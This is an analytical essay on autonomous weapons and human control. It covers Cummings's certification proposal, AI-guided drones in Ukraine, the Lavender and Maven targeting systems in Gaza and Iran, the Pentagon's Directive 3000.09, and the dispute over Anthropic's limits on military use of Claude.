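Cummings's doubts about machine vision rest partly on tests that she reproduced in Technology and Society. The image-recognition software recognized a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but misidentified them in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. An overturned bus is rare in traffic, but Cummings expected such sights to be typical of a battlefield. An enemy could also exploit the weakness, as researchers had already shown with street signs. She therefore left moving targets to people for the time being, despite errors like those of the F-15 pilots.

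Cummings (2026) remains skeptical of the technology in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, arguing from driverless car crashes that engineers still do not know all the ways machine vision can fail. She again rejects a ban, this time because the same AI runs household devices and plans airliner routes, and repeats her call for meaningful human certification. Her new proposals are mostly about testing. Because simulations cannot be relied on to reveal failures that nobody has thought of, she wants governments to build physical test ranges and agree on specific test procedures through the United Nations and NATO. She considers this more urgent because the American government has cut its AI testing workforce.

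Cummings is stricter about generative AI. Her 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calls for a moratorium on using it to control or direct any weapon until engineers can predict when it will hallucinate, or make things up. The moratorium follows from her own standard, since nobody could certify a weapon whose errors are unpredictable, although it resembles the bans she opposes. She does not think human supervision would solve the problem, because operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and prone to automation bias. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly argues that debates about human oversight draw attention away from how inaccurate generative AI is.

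Part of Cummings's evidence is now out of date. She relies heavily on tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model that in one study planned successfully without significant human help in only about 12 per cent of attempts. Newer models complete long software projects and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so her general claims that generative AI cannot reason or do mathematics reliably no longer hold. Her demand for predictability is less affected, because a model can become far more capable on average and still fail unexpectedly, and a commander cannot tell from its average performance whether it will fail on a particular target.

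### The Tomahawk and the remaining disagreement

Cummings uses "autonomous" differently from Scharre and Horowitz. For her, an automated system applies clear rules to unambiguous data, while an autonomous one interprets its surroundings and makes decisions under uncertainty. She therefore describes the Tomahawk as a hybrid and cites it as proof that offensive autonomous weapons already work. Scharre and Horowitz would call it semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the building it strikes.

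This difference weakens one of her arguments against a ban, that it would outlaw precise weapons already in use. Campaigners mainly wanted to ban weapons that select their own targets, and the Tomahawk does not. Her other arguments do not depend on the missile. She points out that rogue actors would ignore a ban, and that a ban would rule out future weapons that might make fewer mistakes than people. But the Tomahawk is poor evidence that such weapons will come, since hitting a mapped building is very different from telling fighters from civilians.

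The Harpy, which searches an area for radars that nobody has located, would be a better test of Cummings's proposal. She does not specify whether "any hostile radar in this valley" counts as a target. If it does, she would let a sufficiently well-tested weapon choose among targets that no person has seen. She probably means this, since she discusses certifying weapons for "dynamic and emergent targets". Otherwise, her certified weapon would only have to recognise something a person has already picked, and Scharre and Horowitz would class it as semi-autonomous.

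Cummings's disagreement with Horowitz and Scharre is narrower than her word "illusory" suggests, because their third component of control also includes testing. Both sides would approve a Tomahawk strike on a correctly located arms depot.

Cummings sets a stricter standard than Horowitz and Scharre on what tests have to prove. Horowitz and Scharre want testing to ensure that people understand a weapon well enough to control its effects, so a fairly crude weapon could pass if its crew knew its limits and used it only far from civilians. Cummings would reject that weapon if people could do the job better.

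Her standard requires people to know less at the time of an attack. For example, a commander might approve attacks on military trucks along a certain road and send out a weapon that has proved better than any pilot at telling military trucks from civilian ones. Cummings could accept this, because a person has approved the targets and the weapon has passed its tests. Horowitz and Scharre would presumably also ask whether the commander knows enough about that road on that day, such as whether refugees have started using abandoned army trucks. They would treat the test results as part of what the commander needs to know, while Cummings would let the weapon's proven accuracy make up for some of what the commander does not know.

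### Whether tests can show that a weapon is better than people

Cummings acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to run the tests her standard requires. Neural networks work with probabilities, and engineers cannot predict when they will misidentify something. In her 2025 paper, Cummings called for a new science of testing and noted that the American military had made slow progress on the problem for twenty years. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has proposed initially investing $80 million to $100 million over five years in research on machine learning for safety-critical uses.

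Under Cummings's rule, an untested weapon stays out of service, so the lack of a testing method is not an argument against restricting it. The rule works as long as someone has the power to withhold a certificate. In the middle of a war, a government may decide that its existing tests are good enough. Cummings wants international standards, but she does not explain who would enforce them against a state that was losing a war.

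Even a well-designed test can become obsolete, because enemies adapt. If a weapon learns to recognise tanks by their outline, the enemy will change the outline. A certificate would therefore have to expire or apply only to stated conditions, and testers would have to include people whose job is to fool the weapon. Enemies deceive people too. Cummings recalls a factory in Iraq that American aircraft bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, but the United States considered the sign a ruse and said the plant made biological weapons, a claim that is still disputed.

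The same software may run in thousands of weapons, so a trick that fools one copy is likely to fool them all until engineers correct it, whereas a trick that fools one pilot may not fool the next. But engineers can also correct every copy faster than a military can retrain thousands of pilots. Whether this advantage outweighs the danger depends on how soon someone notices the trick.

A test also needs a human standard for comparison, and the Black Hawk case shows how much the result depends on which standard is chosen. A weapon could easily outperform two pilots who looked for a few seconds and skipped a required radio call, but it would be much harder to outperform pilots who had followed their orders, made a second pass and heard what the AWACS crew knew. Cummings compares the weapon with people "in similar circumstances", but armed forces create many of those circumstances themselves.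 A service that trained its crews badly, as the US Army did with Patriot, would make its machines look better. The fairest comparison is probably with a well-trained team that has help from machines and all the information and time the situation allows.

Testers would also have to decide how to weigh different kinds of mistakes. A weapon that never fired would never hit a friendly helicopter, but it would let every enemy through. One that fired readily might stop more attacks but also kill more civilians. A single score for being "better than people" would hide this choice, which is moral and political as well as technical.

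### Average performance and the people it kills

Suppose tests overcame all these problems and showed that pilots hit the wrong vehicle in three of every 1,000 attacks, while a certified weapon did so in only one. Cummings's argument for using the weapon would then be very strong. Anyone who still preferred pilots would have to justify two additional wrongful attacks per 1,000 to the families of the people killed in them.

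But a good average does not settle who is responsible for an attack that still goes wrong. Hamre testified that of more than 900 targets in the 1999 air campaign, the embassy was the only one that officials had misidentified while preparing it, and he put the system's success rate at 99.9 per cent. That record did not satisfy China, whose government called the American explanation "unconvincing" and demanded severe punishment of those responsible, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*.

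Cummings concedes that people make mistakes in approving targets but considers the line of accountability "quite clear". The aftermath of the bombing suggests otherwise. The CIA took eleven months to discipline anyone, and then acknowledged that many people at all levels were to blame, as Swan (2000) reported for Voice of America in *CIA-Embassy*. It dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. One operative later sued, and his lawyers said he was among the mid- and lower-ranking employees "falsely blamed", the Associated Press reported in *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but called the payment voluntary to avoid admitting legal liability, as Dumbaugh (2000) explains in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for Congress.

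Responsibility was also unclear in the Black Hawk case, even though humans had direct control. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialled only one, a member of the AWACS crew, who was acquitted. The Air Force dropped a charge of negligent homicide against the wingman. Both pilots received reprimands, and the Air Force's chief of staff later barred them from flying duties for three years. An officer who considered the case against the AWACS crew advised against charging them with homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was an independent and unforeseeable act that came between the crew's mistakes and the deaths (GAO).

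With a certified weapon, everyone involved could use the same reasoning to avoid blame. The manufacturer could blame the commander who chose the conditions, the commander could point to the certificate, and the testers could say that the enemy had done something new. Cummings's scheme would need rules that assign each of them a duty in advance, much as Miller proposes for people who take part in a strike together. Such rules seem feasible and might make responsibility clearer than it was in 1994 or 1999.

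Certification would not answer Human Rights Watch's objection that a machine cannot understand the value of a life. Cummings could reply that a pilot who looks for three seconds and fires does not show much understanding of it either. That is a fair criticism of the F-15 pilots, but it does not show that people should stop trying to understand the value of a life before they fire.

The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in every attack. A commander who has reason to doubt a particular target may not attack it just because the weapon usually identifies targets correctly.

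### Approved targets that are wrong

The embassy bombing poses the most direct problem for certification, because every weapon used in it performed well and a more accurate bomb would still have hit the embassy. Certifying a weapon's design can make an attack more likely to hit the target officials approved, but this helps only if they approved the right target.

Cummings partly answers this, since she wants strict criteria for choosing targets as well as for designing weapons. But she describes the requirements for weapons in much more detail than those for officials. Hamre's proposals suggest what certifying a target might involve. Each file could describe how an analyst had located the building, so that senior officers could question a doubtful method. Standards could be higher for an office block in a city than for an oil refinery, which is easy to recognise in a photograph. The CIA and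 the military also promised to record embassy moves and update their databases faster. Reviewers would need sources that were independent of one another, or they would repeat the circular check that passed the embassy as a supply office.

Even with better files, some errors will surface only after approval. The CIA's director commended the officer who had tried to raise doubts, according to The Independent, but no procedure had brought those doubts to anyone who could cancel the attack. Cummings's criticism of real-time control does not apply to this kind of intervention, because the officer was not in a cockpit, under fire or short of time when he first called Naples. A missile that flies 1,000 miles also leaves time for a similar warning, if someone is responsible for receiving it and can still divert the missile.

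## Attack drones in Ukraine and AI target lists in Gaza

Armed forces already divide the work of an attack between people and machines roughly as Cummings proposes, though without the certificates she wants. In Ukraine, some drone operators choose a vehicle to attack and let software fly the last stretch, because Russian jamming may cut the radio link. In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American forces have used software at an earlier stage, to help draw up lists of targets for people to approve. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the equipment or from armies at war, and both groups have reasons to mislead.

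### How a drone finishes an attack without its link

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. The operator watches live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by hand. Both sides jam the control signal with radio noise, and a drone that loses the signal usually crashes. The signal often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is flying low and close to enemy jammers.

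Guidance software takes over for this last stretch. The operator flies the drone towards the target, finds it in the video and marks it. A small onboard computer then picks out the marked object in each new picture and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on, but the operator can no longer see what is in front of it or call it off. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which a drone travelling at 100 kilometres per hour would fly in four to 36 seconds.

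Ukrainian companies develop such software as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Jamming also blocks or falsifies the satellite navigation that longer-range drones use. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) gives the Ukrainian government's account of the solution. The drone compares the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite images, much as a Tomahawk missile does. For the final approach it switches from manual to autonomous control, and its software looks for military equipment in the video. A person has still chosen the target if the drone's instructions are to hit the fuel tank at a particular spot, but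 not if they are to hit any launcher near that spot.

### Figures on use and accuracy

Few drones had this software until recently. Breaking Defense reported that CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar found Ukraine had ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent, definitely used AI guidance. The true number may have been higher. According to the website Trench Art, Ukrainian units then adopted AI targeting on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

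In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). The figure comes from one side in the war. It covers all drones, including those that a person steers all the way to the target, so it is little evidence of autonomy. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) described military AI in March as still mainly human-in-the-loop. In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator (*Without GPS and Constant Communication*, 2026).

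The evidence on hit rates is weaker. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50 and claims that it makes a strike up to four times as likely to succeed as one flown by hand. This is the best case, and the benefit depends on the hit rate without the module. If only one hand-flown drone in ten reached its target through heavy jamming, a fourfold improvement would still mean six misses in ten. Even an accurate hit rate would measure only how often drones struck what their operators had marked, not how many of those targets were lawful.

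Software has more trouble when it must find the target itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). This is also a manufacturer's estimate, but a developer has little reason to invent a weakness in the technology. It suggests that Ukrainian units have a practical reason to let people choose the targets, apart from law or ethics.

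### Three drones under the 2015 definitions

Suppose an operator marks a tank in the video, then loses the link, and the drone flies on and hits that tank. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous and has a human in the loop, because the operator decided on this individual target. Nobody could have stopped the drone in its last 30 seconds, just as nobody can recall the fighter pilot's missile. The drone operator also had a better look at the target than the pilot, who had only radar data.

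Suppose the tank drives behind a barn and the software loses it. A few seconds later a tank comes out on the other side, and the drone attacks. If the drone is designed to attack only the marked tank and otherwise give up, it is still semi-autonomous, even if this turns out to be a different tank, because the definition depends on which targets the weapon is intended to engage, and any weapon can hit the wrong target. But if the drone is designed to attack whatever looks most like the lost tank, the operator has chosen only a type of target in a small area, and the drone is autonomous.

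The only difference between these two designs may be how close a resemblance the software requires, which an inspector could not see from outside. Gubrud's anti-ship missile poses a similar problem, but the drone has much less time to go wrong because its search lasts seconds, provided that its programmers limit the duration and range of the search. The risk to civilians also depends on the surroundings, since confusing two tanks in an armoured column does them no harm, while the same mistake with trucks on a road that refugees are using could kill a family.

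A drone that flies to an area and attacks any vehicle it recognises is autonomous, like the Harpy. An operator who can watch the attack and call it off is on the loop as long as the link to the drone works. If an enemy cuts that link by jamming it, the operator is out of the loop, even though the drone itself has not changed. Commanders who expect jamming should therefore assume from the start that nobody will be able to intervene.

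Some drones may fall between the first case and the third. Radio Svoboda's Martyshchenko (2026) quotes someone who praises AI for spotting a target from a kilometre away and putting a square around it when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who waits until the target is clearly visible still chooses it in the ordinary sense, but one who simply accepts the square is approving a target that software proposed.

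### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone chose its own targets in battle predates the widespread use of guidance software in Ukraine. It comes from a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts on fighting in Libya the year before. The panel said the Tripoli government's forces had used armed drones and loitering munitions to pursue the retreating troops and supply convoys of their rival, Khalifa Haftar. It said these weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning that it could find and attack a target without a link to its operator.

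The panel did not describe a particular attack in which software had selected the target, or establish that anyone had died in one. Some news reports nevertheless concluded that a machine had hunted down and killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack by itself and said that an operator had to select the target and give the command. But STM had an interest in saying so, and its marketing had mentioned an autonomous mode.

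Crootof defines autonomous weapons by what they are capable of, so having such a mode could be enough to make the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon. But it would not prove that soldiers used the mode in Libya. Wreckage alone would probably not show whether they did, because the same drone could have struck the same truck whether or not an operator chose the target. Investigators would need the drone's stored data or a reliable witness from the unit that launched it.

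### The allegations about Lavender

The Israeli military has used several digital tools in its war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three used in targeting. The Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups, so that the military can label them as targets. "Where's Daddy?" is supposed to determine when a target is in a particular place, so that the military can attack him there.

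Most of the specific allegations about Lavender come from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, based on unnamed sources. The Guardian reported that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). According to the sources, as summarised in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel’s Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists early in the war, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. By this account, the army knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

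If that error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The check that the source described would have caught few of these errors, because it could show that the machine had marked a woman, but not that a marked man merely had a relative or an old acquaintance in Hamas. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. These figures are only illustrative, since the number of people on the list is not the number that the army attacked.

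The army rejected the central claims. In a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definitions, and that commanders had to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

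Part of this reply is compatible with the allegations, because the army described what its rules required while Abraham's sources described what officers did, and soldiers under pressure do not always follow the rules. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software rated people as likely militants. The army had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That does not necessarily contradict its later denial, which concerned identifying people, whereas the Gospel listed buildings.

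RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army gives access to its systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy. A later NZ Herald report, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen people, supports this reading. People familiar with the army's practices said that it had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it considered acceptable. Some argued that automation had made this possible by quickly producing large numbers of targets, including low-level militants.

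The philosophers Renic and Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), go further and argue that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". This is hard to establish from outside. A rating system can lengthen or shorten a target list, depending on how strong a link to an armed group its users require. People set that requirement and decide how many civilians they are prepared to kill for each target. If the allegations are correct, these decisions affected far more lives than any single 20-second review.

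### American targeting in Iran

American officials have been more open about using AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it using Pentagon demonstrations, company documents and other sources. Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each. A user can select one, compare the weapons that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the software's labels, which Maven lets them do quickly.

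The scale of the attacks is better documented than how people reviewed them. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals do not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at the same time and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

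In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq, according to CSIS. A team that small has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also found the details of its use unclear.

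Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets ranked by importance. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Claude is a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets directly.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are at least two years old. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. At those rates, Maven would have failed Cummings's requirement to do better than people. CSIS considers the system dramatically better now, but the Pentagon would have to publish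 newer results to show whether it is now more accurate than the analysts who check it.

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts exceed 170. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change, leaving an outdated record uncorrected, as had happened in Belgrade.

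It is unclear how much AI contributed to the Iran school strike. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who also blamed people working from outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have had to compare them with older images to notice the change. Defense One, however, takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets the military choose targets faster than people can check them.

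According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that Maven had recommended the site for attack. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October.

The competing explanations are compatible. People failed to update the record, and any system that quickly turns records into target lists leaves less time to discover such failures. Blaming "human error" does not show that human control worked, since catching an out-of-date record is one of the main purposes of human review.

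### Whether approval in seconds is enough

Under the 2015 definitions, a bomb that an officer aims at a house on a computer-generated list is semi-autonomous, because a person has decided to attack that house, however briefly they thought about it. Horowitz and Scharre's first two components of meaningful human control are stricter, requiring an informed decision and enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful.

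Neither component sets a minimum time, and the person who gives final approval may rely on other people's work, as long as someone in the chain has examined the evidence. If an analyst had spent a day confirming that a man commanded a rocket unit, and a lawyer had reviewed the expected harm to his neighbours, an officer could read their conclusions and make an informed decision to approve the attack in 20 seconds.

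If Abraham's sources are right, nobody had to check why the machine had marked a target. The officer knew that the machine had marked the target, that the target was a man, and that the machine was wrong about one time in ten. This fails both components of meaningful human control, because the decision was conscious but hardly informed, and nobody could ensure that an attack was lawful without knowing why the target counted as a combatant. The officer knew little more than a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If the army's account is right, analysts had independently verified each target before anyone approved it, and the attacks could meet both components.

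Minab is different because the people involved may have believed in good faith that they had enough information. Horowitz and Scharre judge lawfulness by what people know about the target, which allows for honest mistakes. But the law also requires every feasible check, and comparing two satellite images of a fixed building before a planned attack seems feasible.

Faster software will make the earlier checks more important. Rozouvan (2026) spoke to Palantir's representatives in May and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company's software can go straight from a person's approval of a target to firing the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. No one else would then have a chance to question the approval before the weapon fired.

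A drone operator who marks a specific vehicle in Ukraine exercises more judgement than an officer who approves a name in the way Abraham's sources described. The operator has seen the target shortly before the attack and can decide against it on evidence other than a machine's recommendation. The video may not show who is inside the vehicle, and the operator cannot react if civilians appear after the link is lost, but the drone flies without the link for only seconds. Approving a name in Gaza would involve more human judgement than the drone attack if the drone attacked any vehicle it found in an area, or if analysts had examined the name as thoroughly as the Israeli army's rules require.

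## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and the order to rewrite it

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rule on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. It requires both human judgement about the use of force and testing beforehand, so it includes some of what Horowitz and Scharre want and some of what Cummings wants. It also requires extra approval for some weapons. If the US Army wanted a new drone that flies to an area and attacks any tank it recognises there, three senior officials would have to approve it before full development began, and again before soldiers could use it. A drone that attacks only a vehicle its operator has marked would only have to go through the ordinary process for buying weapons. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

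### Judgement, testing and training

The latest public version of the directive is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its main requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, but not cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

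The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement here is broader than control of the weapon. Someone has to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and determine that using it would be lawful, but need not choose each target. An American crew with a weapon like the Harpy could therefore exercise the required judgement by studying a valley and deciding to send the weapon there, without knowing which radar it would hit.

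Most of the other requirements are meant to make sure the weapon then does what those people expect. Testers have to try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon has to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or ask an operator before continuing. Its controls have to be easy for trained operators to understand, show what the system is doing and which actions are left to the operator, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off.

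The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and the training must cover the limits of the weapon's autonomy, including when an enemy interferes with it. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have benefited from such training.

Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, testers have to show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Once it is in service, new software requires new tests, and the military branch that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in its surroundings that might make the old tests unreliable.

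Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never attacking anything. That is reasonable for a weapon, but the directive does not specify what level is acceptable or set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on those thresholds.

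### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do, so some weapons, such as missiles that lock on after launch, could meet both. The directive classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on.

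The directive is stricter about weapons with two modes. A sentry gun that could either wait for its operator's consent or fire by itself would need senior approval, even if its crew promised to use only the first mode. This rule is close to Crootof's test of capability.

The first senior review comes before formal development, so research and early design work can go ahead without it. Formal development begins at a fixed stage of the buying process for major programmes, and after an early review of the design for others. At this senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that the plans for testing are adequate. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.

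Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials examine evidence rather than plans. By then, the services must have shown that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow appropriate human judgement, and lawyers must have finished their review.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
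- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or very heavy attacks, and that target only objects.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again targeting only objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

Patriot belongs to the second group, so the system involved in the best-documented deaths from an American weapon of this general type would not need senior approval under the rule. It would still have to meet the requirements on testing, controls and training. But the Army failed to act on its own test results before the war, and a senior review might have made it do so. The Pentagon presumably exempts such defences because crews need them urgently and have used them for decades.

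In an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for any weapon.

### No ban and no human in the loop

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* disputes the common belief, shared by some in the military, that the directive requires a human in the loop. It quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, as saying in February 2021 that existing policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement", and says he is "simply wrong".

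The directive contains a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, so it does not ban them. Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense, that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". People misunderstand the directive because "human judgment over the use of force" sounds as though a person approves each shot, and because an extra review that few weapons have to face can look like a prohibition.

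A milder version of the same belief appears in Tan's otherwise careful article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Tan thinks that on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. The text cannot establish this, because it requires approval for such weapons but does not show whether officials have approved any. Tan acknowledges that the Pentagon has never directly stated that it has not deployed them, and mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one that might eventually produce such a weapon.

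### From the 2012 version to the 2023 version

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. The department made administrative changes to it in 2017. The directive that replaced it differs in small ways, but several of them affect which weapons need approval.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
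| Limits on an attack | The time the commander intended | The time and the geographic area |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks; a general class or model does not count |
| Exempt supervised defences | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not target people | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels; objects only |
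| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not then choose new targets | No separate clause |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| Waivers | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate rules | Five ethical principles and extra tests |

The mention of geographic area is probably the most useful addition. The Harpy can search a wider area for longer than an ordinary homing missile can, but the 2012 text limited only the time.

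The loss of the clause on communications is less alarming than it looks, because a drone designed to pick its own targets whenever the enemy jammed its link would have an autonomous mode and would need senior approval under the 2023 text. But the old clause stated directly what must not happen when the link fails, and designers now have to work that out from the definitions. Since jamming is so common in Ukraine, a direct instruction seems worth having.

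The change to waivers is also smaller than it looks, because another part of the 2023 directive still requires the services to legally review every weapon they buy or modify. A waiver removes only the senior officials' duty to check that the review is complete.

Horowitz led the update as the first director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, according to Inside Defense. Eight years earlier, he and Scharre had reworded the Pentagon's definitions to stress that a person must choose a specific target. The directive's new definition of a specific target group does much the same, since "enemy tanks" in general can no longer qualify. But the directive still defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do, whereas Horowitz and Scharre's definition referred to what a weapon "is intended" to do.

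Horowitz called the revised directive "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense found that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and now included a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to make the weapons easier to bring into service. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but thought the directive did not adequately address the ethical and legal concerns.

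These descriptions are compatible because a clear procedure makes the review harder to evade and also makes it easier to get a weapon approved. Before 2023, a programme manager proposing an autonomous weapon could not be sure what the review involved, and such uncertainty discourages people about as much as a rule against such weapons would.

### Anthropic's two refusals

The directive regulates what the Pentagon does with a weapon but gives the companies that supply the technology no say. This became a public dispute in early 2026.

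The Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, worth up to $200 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the Pentagon was using its model, Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some uses and try to restrict them. News reports had linked Claude to the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

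That same month the Pentagon ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms, but it refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States.

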